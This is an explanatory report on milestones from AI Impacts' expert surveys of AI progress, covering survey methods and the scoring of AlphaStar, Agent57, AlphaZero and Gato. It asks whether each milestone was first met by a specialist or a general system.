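# Which Milestones in Expert Surveys of AI Were First Met by General Systems and Which by Specialist Ones

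## The surveys and their lists of milestones

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of surveys in which machine-learning researchers estimate when AI will reach particular levels of ability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. One question is about when machines will outdo people at everything. Others are about single tasks, such as winning the World Series of Poker, folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, or matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. These single tasks are the survey's milestones, and there were 32 in 2016 and 39 by 2023.

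Ten years later, the list also serves as a record of how AI has progressed. A specialist system, such as a program that only plays poker, can meet a milestone, and so can a general one, such as a chatbot that also translates and writes code. Which kind of system met each milestone first is evidence about whether AI advances mainly through systems built for one task or through systems that do many.

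### Four rounds of answers

The first round ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded. Because researchers with strong views might be keener to answer, the team kept the survey to about 12 minutes and did not mention its content in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. The respondents had spent fewer years in the field, 8.6 on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations. These differences probably matter little, since neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected machines to surpass humans at every task. Forecasts differed much more by region. The combined forecast was 30 years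 for respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years for those with degrees from North America.

The 2022 round drew 738 respondents from the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS). AI Impacts ran the third round in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this round drew 2,778 respondents from six venues and that widening the pool had no notable effect on opinion. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of the two earlier rounds.

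AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 round had more respondents.

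| Round | Answers collected | Venues | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance that machines beat humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The last column concerns what the surveys call high-level machine intelligence: unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 figure as 2059; small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.) The forecast depends heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, Portfolio reports, the date was 2098. In 2016 the same change moved the forecast from 45 years away to 122. Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.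 The milestones are easier to check than these forecasts, which concern an event decades away and vary widely with how it is described. The milestones are concrete tasks, and researchers expected many of them to be met within a few years.

Portfolio gives the two broad forecasts from the 2024 round but no dates for individual milestones, so a comparison of milestone forecasts has to end with the 2023 round.

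In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put similar questions to 296 researchers who had presented at ICML and NeurIPS, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers with those from 2016. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts requires every task, so the two surveys' headline dates are not directly comparable. *Forecasting AI Progress* also covers near-term milestones, including writing a bestselling novel and beating the best human players at a game.

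### The 39 milestones

The 2016 team wrote its questions after interviewing machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts reused all 32 milestones in 2022 and 2023, with minor edits to keep the descriptions accurate. It kept even any that its staff might have judged already achieved, so a milestone's presence on the 2023 list is not evidence that it was still unmet in 2023.

Several of the seven additions are long projects that a machine would have to complete by itself: coding a payment processing site from scratch, downloading an open-source language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a new purpose), replicating a good machine-learning paper, and researching and writing one. The additions also include installing the electrical wiring in a new home and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 39 milestones divide by subject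 as follows.

| Domain | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | Poker; StarCraft II; Go with no more practice games than a human has had; Angry Birds; all Atari games; half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play; an unfamiliar computer game at novice level; explaining a machine's moves to a layman |
| Translation, speech and images | 9 | Include translating as well as a fluent amateur, translating a newly discovered language from one parallel text, transcribing accented speech in noise, reading aloud like a voice actor, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it |
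| Questions, essays, code and research | 11 | Include answering three kinds of factual question, writing a school history essay, writing simple Python programs, building the payment site, and writing the machine-learning paper |
| Mathematics and physical laws | 4 | The Putnam competition; publishable theorems; a long-standing unsolved problem; the equations that govern a virtual world |
| Songs and novels | 3 | A song good enough for the US Top 40; a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's work; a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list |
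| Robots | 4 | Folding laundry; assembling any LEGO set; winning a 5-kilometre race on two legs; wiring a house |

These short names leave out important details of the survey questions. According to the 2016 paper's abstract, researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. That date came from a question about an easier task, translating about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". Other milestones are stricter than their names suggest. The one on telephone banking requires a system to do the job as well as human operators without annoying customers more than the operators do, and the one on Go limits the machine to as many practice games as the best players have played. According to the Go question, Lee Sedol, one of those players, had played perhaps 50,000 games, while DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had played about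 a hundred million against itself.

Respondents to the 2023 survey were to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, even if none would choose to. A milestone can therefore become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it, and some might never be demonstrated because nobody tries.

### How the answers become a date

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of numbers for a milestone, each pair consisting of a date and the probability that the task will be feasible by then. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to the three points, using the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale. In 2016 they fitted it by least squares, choosing for each respondent the parameters that minimised the sum of (F(t) − p)² over the three pairs, where t is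 the time from the survey, p is the stated probability and F(t) is the height of the curve at t.

They then average the curves. With n respondents, the combined probability at time t is (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, and the forecast median is the time at which this average reaches 50%. This is different from the average of the respondents' own medians. Suppose one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 5 years and another's after 50, and both have the simplest gamma shape, the exponential. After 13 years the first curve is at about 84% and the second at about 16%, so the combined median is 13 years, while the average of the two medians is 27.5 years.

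In the 2016 survey, each milestone went to a random subset of the sample, and between 24 people (for StarCraft) and 52 (for the equations of a virtual world) answered. In the 2023 survey, each respondent saw four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The 2016 medians therefore come from much smaller samples, and a difference of a year or so between two of them may be due to chance.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Using gamma curves affects the scoring of old milestones. Such a curve starts from zero at the time of the survey and eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that a task has already been achieved or never will be. Even if most respondents in 2023 had believed that a task had already been achieved, the procedure would still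 have returned a median slightly in the future.

The way the survey asks for the three pairs is a larger complication. In 2023, half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing, which gave them probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years. The other half got the fixed-years framing, which gave them dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. (The 2016 paper gives the dates as 10, 25 and 50 years.) Fixed years produce later forecasts, even though both versions ask for points on the same curve and a perfectly consistent forecaster would end up with the same median either way. The difference can be big. For high-level machine intelligence in 2023, the median was 34 years under fixed years and 17 under fixed probabilities.

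The reason for this is uncertain. The dates in the question may suggest a scale, so that someone who reads "50 years" starts to think in decades. The format may also make near-term forecasts less precise. If the earliest date offered is ten years away, a respondent can't directly say whether a task will take two years or eight, and the answer has to be inferred from the fitted curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, and they averaged the two. The 2023 team did the same, with equal weights.

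The 2016 medians in the supplement to their paper are these combined figures, and "2016 median" refers to them from here on. They range from 3 years for Angry Birds to 43.4 years for a machine that routinely proves publishable theorems. The median for the Putnam competition is 33.8 years, or about 2050. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would give somewhat different dates, probably earlier on the whole.

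Researchers in 2016 put 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. For 2023, the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues contradicts itself on the equivalent count. It says that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and then lists six that did not:

- finding the equations of a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a machine-learning paper (12)
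- wiring a house (17)
- researching and writing a machine-learning paper (19)
- proving publishable theorems (22)
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27)

Six is the safer number, since each of the tasks has its own figure. Only two of them, the virtual world and the theorems, were on the original list, where twelve tasks were more than ten years away in 2016. The passing of seven years explains some of that change, but not the change for the Putnam competition and the bestselling novel. Their 2016 medians were about 2050 and 2049, and by 2023 both were at most ten years away, so researchers had brought each forward by at least fifteen years. The change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds was smaller, with 21 of the 32 shared milestones moving earlier and 11 moving later, for an average shift of one year.

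### What the questions leave open

All of these dates are estimates of when AI will be able to do something. The milestone questions don't cover what sort of AI will do it, though a few other surveys have included that question. The supplement to the 2016 paper calls the milestones "narrow", in contrast to high-level machine intelligence, but the word describes the tasks and doesn't specify whether a narrow or a broad machine will perform them.

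Some of the wordings do restrict the method. The LEGO robot has to use non-specialised hardware, and the system that learns to sort long lists of numbers may not have the form of the solution in advance. The Atari milestone comes closest to requiring generality, because it asks for better play than professional game testers on every Atari game "using no game-specific knowledge". Yet a laboratory could satisfy even that wording by training a single learning algorithm from scratch on each game, which would produce dozens of separate players that could each play only one game.

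## Deciding whether and when a milestone was met

The milestones' short names leave out conditions, so a scorer needs the text that respondents read, which is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The supplement to Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper on the survey also describes all 32 milestones, but it is not a safe substitute. Its StarCraft description breaks off after saying that the system must beat the best human players "at least 50", probably because a percent sign starts a comment in the typesetting language LaTeX and makes the rest of the line disappear. The missing words include a condition that the system must play from a video of the screen, and the StarCraft verdict depends on that condition.

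### From the wording to a date

A scorer can treat every milestone in the same way:

1. Read the full wording of the question.
2. List its conditions: whom the system has to match or beat, what inputs it may use, how much training it may have, and how wide a range of cases it has to handle.
3. Find the earliest public demonstration that could satisfy them.
4. Date the milestone twice, once under a strict reading, which requires every condition, and once under a lenient reading, which accepts a close equivalent as long as the scorer states the gap.
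5. Record who checked the result.

Deciding whether a milestone was met is mostly a matter of listing its conditions. The human comparison group varies between milestones. A laundry robot has to keep up with the median employee of a clothing store, while a running robot has to beat the fastest human runners. Some questions restrict what the system may learn from. The one on newly discovered languages allows a single document in both languages, and the one on unfamiliar computer games allows less than ten minutes of play. Others require breadth, so a system that translates only French and English news articles would not meet a milestone that covers most types of text and most popular languages. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) splits the wording of the Atari milestone into its conditions and judges each one separately.

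Under a strict reading alone, some milestones would count as unmet because of a phrase that many respondents may have missed in a 12-minute survey. A lenient reading alone would depend too much on the scorer, who already knows what AI systems have done and can nearly always find one that comes close. Giving the date under each reading, and stating how the demonstration differs from the milestone's wording, lets readers see where they disagree with the scoring.

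A milestone's date is the day the result became public, which can be weeks or months after the system achieved it. A developer's report on its own system is weaker evidence than a competition with outside judges or a system that other people can try.

### Feasible but never shown

Respondents forecast when a leading lab would be able to do a task within a year if it tried. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, since it may just mean that nobody tried.

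In Angry Birds, players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. Researchers in 2016 expected machines to surpass the best players within three or four years. In April 2020 Grace noted that this had not happened, and Niel Bowerman, a reader of her post, wondered whether any major lab had tried with enough computing power. If none had, the milestone could have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

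A record of demonstrations therefore undercounts the tasks that AI could do, especially those that labs have lost interest in, and each task may have become feasible before its recorded date. This could also distort the comparison between specialist and general systems. Suppose a lab could have built a specialist program for some task in 2019 but saw no reason to, and a general-purpose model was found to do the task in 2025. The general-purpose model would be recorded as the first to meet the milestone, although a specialist system could have met it six years earlier.

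A milestone counts as first met only when someone has shown it in public, because anyone can look up the date of a demonstration. A scorer could instead infer feasibility from partial results, as Grace did when she judged the Atari milestone more likely than not feasible based on a system tested on 57 games. That is closer to what the survey asked, but it relies on a guess about what a lab could do in a year, which nobody can check until a lab tries.

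### Levermore's scoring of March 2023

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, seems to have published the only scoring of the whole 2016 list. He too relied on public demonstrations, counting a milestone as met if an AI system had publicly passed it by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since a lab may need up to a year to carry out a task after it becomes feasible, he compared the results with what researchers had forecast for five and a half years. This adjustment doesn't account for feasible tasks that no lab takes up.

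By this rule AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones:

- winning at poker
- explaining a machine's moves in a game
- grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects
- making a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- sorting long lists
- writing simple Python programs
- answering factual questions, which the survey divides into three milestones

Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for his count of ten. The interval extends further above the count than below it, which fits his view that the count was probably conservative, because labs may have achieved more than they had disclosed. He also called his verdicts a little subjective and warned that he had written the post quickly, without Rethink Priorities' usual checks.

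He changed two of these verdicts on 3 March, two days after publication, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, the copy of his post on the forum LessWrong. StarCraft went from met to unmet and the explanation of moves from unmet to met, so the total stayed at ten, but the forecasters' Brier score (a measure of error) got slightly worse. Such quick revisions are a reason to take the wide interval seriously.

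Levermore's rule excludes abilities that a developer has built but not yet released, and this affected his verdict on the school history essay. He had marked the milestone unmet, and some readers objected. One of them had a history teacher grade a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not the high grade that the milestone requires. When OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, Levermore thought that it met the milestone and that OpenAI had probably finished developing its abilities by February. He still kept the milestone marked as unmet because OpenAI had not made the model public by his cut-off date.

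### StarCraft II as a worked example

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. The survey question requires a system to beat the best human players at least half the time when "given a video of the screen". It sets no limit on training or speed of play. It also leaves open whether the system has to master all three of the game's races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each of which needs different strategies.

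AlphaStar, a program by DeepMind, is the obvious candidate. Its main results came in three settings.

| When | Opponents | Result | How AlphaStar saw the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Two professionals, TLO (Dario Wünsch) and MaNa (Grzegorz Komincz) | Won 5–0 against each | List of units, covering the whole map at once |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | Lost one game | List of units, about one screen's worth at a time |
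| From July 2019 | Players on the official online ladder | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | List of units, with a camera to move around the map |

DeepMind kept the December matches secret until 24 January, when it announced them and broadcast the eleventh game live. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) gives the combined score as one human win in eleven games.

AlphaStar's ten-to-one score is less decisive than it sounds, partly because its opponents were not quite the best in the world. TLO was playing Protoss, which was not his usual race. MaNa did specialise in Protoss, but he seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship circuit, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). "AlphaStar" was also a group of agents that DeepMind had selected from an internal tournament. The two men met a different agent in each of the eleven games, so they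 could not study an opponent and plan for a rematch.

Many observers also thought that AlphaStar had won by acting faster than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) checked this against the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds were slower than his. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between hot keys, which achieved very little, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with every command accurate. In each game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar at some point sustained close to 500 actions a minute or more for five seconds of combat. Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that any professional in his sample had exceeded 400 to 450, and he concluded that the difference had substantially influenced the match.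 AlphaStar's speed is a fair objection to treating the match as a measure of strategy, but it doesn't count against the milestone, because the question allows any speed.

For the ladder games, DeepMind made AlphaStar's playing conditions closer to a human's. The program had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a cap of 22 actions every five seconds, which the company worked out with Wünsch. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports final ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, after a last run of 30 games with each race. All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the top league.

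Reaching Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II takes less skill than beating the best players half the time. The Grandmaster league has room for 200 players in each region. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts AlphaStar within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the best 135. A player at the bottom of that group can expect to win about half of their games against others with the same rating, and fewer against the handful at the top. The ladder pairs players of similar strength, so AlphaStar's rating is not a record of games against champions.

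The format probably also made AlphaStar look stronger than it was. Its opponents didn't know they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games do not directly measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. MaNa had won the January game by finding a weakness, and he could still spot some in the ladder version.

AlphaStar never met the condition about video. In all three settings, the game software gave it a list of units with their positions, health and other attributes. The camera limited which details it received, but it did not have to recognise anything in an image. Korzekwa wrote in September 2019 that, for this reason, the survey's forecast had not yet resolved. In April 2020, Grace wrote that AI seemed close but had not met the prediction exactly as stated.

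The milestone may well have been feasible by 2019. After talking to people who knew more about machine learning than he did, Korzekwa had the impression that playing from video was not out of reach. The evidence is mixed on whether DeepMind could have closed the gap with the best players by lifting the speed limit. In simplified experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, agents with a higher limit played worse, possibly because they learned fine control of their units instead of a variety of strategies. DeepMind published no version that played from video at this level, so the milestone's feasibility in 2019 remains a guess.

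In 2020, Korzekwa applied a looser test to StarCraft, comparing humans and machines only on their ability to beat one another. He put AI at a high professional level in 2018, and a table on the same page labels that level "superhuman". AI Impacts has therefore published both a date for StarCraft and a statement that the forecast was unresolved, which are compatible because they are based on different tests.

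Under the strict reading, the StarCraft milestone has no date, because no system appears to have publicly beaten the best players half the time from video. Under the lenient reading, AlphaStar met it on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind revealed the 5–0 win over MaNa. That win fits the milestone's wording better than AlphaStar's later Grandmaster rating, because it was a series against a leading professional. It still falls well short of the wording, since AlphaStar received a list of units instead of video and MaNa was just below the very top players. A scorer who requires the very best opponents would count the milestone as unmet.

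DeepMind organised the January games itself, but it released the recordings, so Korzekwa could examine them. The ladder games took place on the game's official server. Wünsch, who helped set the limits for them, is also an author of the paper, so his approval of the conditions is not fully independent.

AlphaStar is a specialist system. Its finished networks had learned only from recordings of human StarCraft games and from playing StarCraft against one another, and the version that played on the ladder needed a separate network for each race. Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that the learning techniques themselves are general-purpose and could in principle work in other complex domains.

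## Deciding whether the system was general or specialist

A scorer could defend calling AlphaStar a specialist system if the label describes the program that won the matches, or a general one if it describes the procedure that produced the program. Large language models are hard to classify for a different reason. A lab can take a chatbot that does hundreds of tasks, train it further on one of them, and connect it to software that does part of that task. The resulting system is narrower than the original chatbot but broader than a poker program.

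Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, separate two things that both pass for general: one network design for many tasks, and one network with the same weights for all of them. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what a network does.) In research on games and robot control, they note, it is much more common to keep the design and settings fixed and train different weights for each task. Adding a class for adapted chatbots gives four in all:

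- A specialist system is one that its developers designed and trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks.
- A general method is one learning algorithm that developers train anew for each task, so that each finished system does only one.
- An adapted general model is a broadly trained model that has had further training, or gained purpose-built components, for the task.
- A general-purpose model is one set of weights that serves many unrelated tasks and meets the milestone without a separate version made for it.

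A scorer can assign a class by asking three questions about the system that met the milestone:

1. Do the same weights serve unrelated tasks?
2. Did the developers train a separate version for this task?
3. Does the system rely on components that someone built for this task, such as a search procedure, a proof checker or a simulator?

| Class | Same weights for unrelated tasks? | Separate version for this task? | Components built for this task? |
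|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist system | No | Yes | Usually |
| General method | No | Yes | No, and the same algorithm has worked on other tasks |
| Adapted general model | Yes, before the adaptation | Yes, unless only components were added | Yes, unless only training was added |
| General-purpose model | Yes | No | No |

The terms "unrelated" and "built for the task" need some judgement. Tasks are unrelated if they differ in subject and in their inputs and outputs, as captioning a photograph and stacking blocks do. Two Atari games are related, since in both a player watches a small screen and presses a few buttons. A component counts as built for the task only if it would be useless or much less useful for other tasks, so a search procedure that works unchanged on several games doesn't count. AlphaStar is still a specialist system under this rule, because its networks played only StarCraft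 and depended on an interface that listed the game's units.

### AlphaZero and Gato

Two DeepMind systems that met no milestone make good tests of the rule, because their developers described the training in detail.

AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go and no other knowledge of the games. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, **π**. Once the game has ended with a result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

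(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the result is far off, the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights. The formula doesn't refer to any particular game. Between games, the team changed only the encoding of the board and moves and the amount of random noise used to encourage exploration.

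| Game | Opponent in the 100-game match | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, though it had 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games. Stockfish is clearly a specialist. Its developers had built in the value of each piece, king safety, pawn structure and many other features of chess, and it examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

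On the second question, the paper states, "We trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game." The network that beat Stockfish could not play Go. The third question is harder, because AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game to search ahead, and the rules amount to a perfect simulator. But Silver and colleagues supplied nothing beyond what a human beginner would be told, and they used the same search procedure for all three games, so AlphaZero is a general method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), uses "general" more loosely, crediting AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. That is a reasonable description of the algorithm, but it isn't true of any one of the three networks.

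Gato, by contrast, is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights that Reed and colleagues trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They converted text, image patches, button presses and the forces on robot joints into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next, much as one trains a language model. By the rule, Gato is a general-purpose model.

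Gato was mostly worse than the specialists. Reed and colleagues scored each simulated control task on a scale from 0%, for random behaviour, to 100%, for the specialist agent whose play Gato had learned to imitate. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human on 44 of 51. Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong. On the robot arm, though, it did about as well as a system trained for that task alone. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small enough to control the robot in real time, and they suggest that a larger version might close the gap on Atari.

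Gato's results are a reason to judge breadth separately from success, since a system can be fully general-purpose and meet no milestone. The count of 604 tasks also exaggerates Gato's breadth, because 254 of them take place in a single family of simulated 3D environments.

Further training can also change a network's class. In all of Gato's block-stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. To teach it to put blue on green, the team recorded 500 demonstrations in two hours and 45 minutes, then trained Gato further on these and some simulated ones. It then succeeded 60% of the time, while a system trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. The retrained Gato was an adapted general model, and its broad training had clearly helped. In another experiment, the team left the Atari game Boxing out of the initial training. Broad training gave no benefit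 on that game, and a network starting from random weights seemed to do better.

### The Atari milestone

In 2016, 38 respondents forecast when AI would reach the all-Atari milestone, which requires outplaying professional game testers on every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. Their median forecast was 8.8 years, or early 2025, according to the supplement by Grace and colleagues.

The leading candidate dates from March 2020, when *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first reinforcement-learning agent to score above the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Earlier agents had done very well on most games but failed on a few. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher average score than Agent57 but beat the baseline on only 51 games, and on one, Venture, it did no better than random play.

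The difficult games make different demands. In some, a player has to take hundreds of actions before scoring anything. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. Agent57 deals with the first problem by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it learns from a total reward

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ comes from the game, rⁱ is the bonus for novelty and β sets how much the bonus counts. It learns 32 policies (ways of choosing actions) at once, each with its own β and its own discount factor, which determines how heavily later rewards count against immediate ones. Before each round of play, a controller picks a policy on the basis of recent scores. Agent57 thus adjusts itself to each game without a programmer's help, which is why it plausibly satisfies the condition about game-specific knowledge.

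That adjustment takes a lot of practice. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Later agents learned faster. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 averaged 34 points in Bowling after a billion frames and 240 after 90 billion, while a successor called MEME averaged 262 after 200 million.

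The human baseline is less demanding than it may sound. Grace traced the scores for 49 of the games to a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes, with the sound off. Where the scores for the other eight came from is less clear. She found higher scores online for a few of the games, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may understate what people can do. An agent's result is a percentage of the distance from random play to the tester:

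(agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

This makes some games much easier to pass than others. In Skiing, the tester was nearly perfect, and the best possible run would score only about 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero reached 27,469%. Still, the milestone requires better play than professional testers, so a modest baseline is appropriate. DeepMind's scoring was somewhat generous, since the team used each game's highest average during training as the final result.

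The wording also requires "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. Grace argued that the benchmark's 57 games are a fair sample. Its creators began with 381 games on a Wikipedia list, narrowed them to 123 that had their own page, a single-player mode and a few other properties, and drew 50 of those at random. Her argument is fairly strong for the 123. If six of them had been too hard for Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. The argument is weaker than that figure suggests, because researchers had spent years improving their agents on these games, and it does not cover the games that the filter removed. Grace thought it unlikely that a different set would have needed more than another year's work, so she considered the milestone probably feasible.

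Levermore nevertheless scored the milestone as unmet nearly three years later. His rule counted only public demonstrations, and Agent57 had played only 57 of several hundred Atari games. No system appears to have publicly beaten professional testers on every Atari game, so the milestone has no date under the strict reading. Agent57 met it in March 2020 under the lenient reading.

Agent57 is a general method. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for all 57 Atari games but trained the agent separately on each, so an agent trained on Skiing was no use for Bowling. Its developers considered it the most general Atari agent so far, but under a definition that requires one set of weights, it is 57 specialist systems produced by the same method.

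Reed and colleagues trained an Atari-only network whose classification depends heavily on the definition used. It played 51 games with a single set of weights, so by that standard it was more general than Agent57. But it learned by imitating agents already trained on each game, and it scored below the human average on the seven games where those agents did. Under the four classes it is a specialist system, because Atari games are a narrow family of tasks.

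### What outsiders cannot check

Scorers can classify AlphaZero and Gato with some confidence because DeepMind published how it trained them. For Gato, Reed and colleagues listed the datasets and the share of training each one received. AI companies now disclose far less about their leading models. Anyone with access to a model can test whether the same weights handle unrelated tasks, but can't tell whether the company trained a separate version for a particular result or how much of the training resembled the test. If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't test its breadth either. The label "general-purpose" then depends on the developer's claim, and a scorer should note that.

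The label "general-purpose" can be accurate but misleading when a model has trained heavily on the kind of task being tested. General-purpose models get a lot of training on mathematics and code, where software can often check the answers. A model that wins a mathematics competition may have practised on thousands of similar problems, but it still counts as general-purpose under the rule if no separate version was made for the competition. Gato is a documented example of such training. Its training data included recordings of specialist agents performing the control tasks on which its developers then tested it, so it acquired most of its breadth by learning individual tasks.

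Question three is harder to answer when a model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it information, lets it use tools, stores its notes and may choose the best of many attempts. A harness that serves many kinds of work is comparable to AlphaZero's search procedure and does not change the system's class. A harness written for a single game that turns the screen into a list of objects and legal moves does part of the task, so the combination is an adapted general model. A language model that depends on a proof checker for its mathematics is also an adapted general model. Many harnesses fall between these cases. The best evidence is a second run without the task-specific parts, but developers have little reason to publish one. Gato also had some help in its control results, for which the team by default began each attempt by showing it part of a successful demonstration. That is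 closer to giving instructions than to building a component, though a stricter scorer could disagree.

### A narrower or a wider meaning of "general"

Some readers will want to count only general-purpose models as general. The best argument for this is that even with a general method, a lab needs a separate project for every task. Someone has to choose the task, supply a simulator or a stream of examples, and pay for the training. AlphaZero could not have learned to fold laundry, because nobody can write down the rules of laundry as exactly as those of chess. By contrast, a single trained model that does many things can gain abilities nobody aimed for, and one release can meet several milestones. The same reasoning could support a stricter definition that also excludes any model trained heavily on closely related tasks. That definition would better measure how far abilities carry over, but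 it is almost impossible to apply because developers disclose too little about their training.

The wider definition also counts general methods. Its supporters can point out that AlphaZero replaced decades of work by people who had put their knowledge of chess into programs. An algorithm that doesn't need such knowledge needs mainly computing time to learn a new game, and AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program in under two hours. Shared weights may also matter less than they seem to. A company could put a hundred separately trained networks behind one screen, with a program to send each request to the right one, and a user might never notice. This argument is weaker for requests that fit none of the hundred networks. A single broadly trained network may have learned something that helps with them, as Gato had for the blue and green blocks but not for Boxing.

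The count of general and specialist firsts changes with this choice, and Agent57 is one of the systems that switch sides.

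## Games

Eight of the 39 milestones concern games. Two of them, StarCraft II and the full set of Atari games, have dates only under the lenient reading. Most of the other six set conditions besides playing strength, such as how much a program may practice or whether it may have seen the game before. The medians in the table come from Grace and colleagues (2017) and are counted from the survey in mid-2016.

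| Milestone | Main condition | 2016 median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | No date | July 2019, Pluribus | Specialist system |
| Angry Birds | Beat the best human players on new levels | 3 years (mid-2019) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Go | Beat the best players after no more training games than they have played | 17.6 years (about the start of 2034) | No date | No date | None yet |
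| Half of Atari | Beat novices at half the games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 years (early 2023) | No date | No date | None yet |
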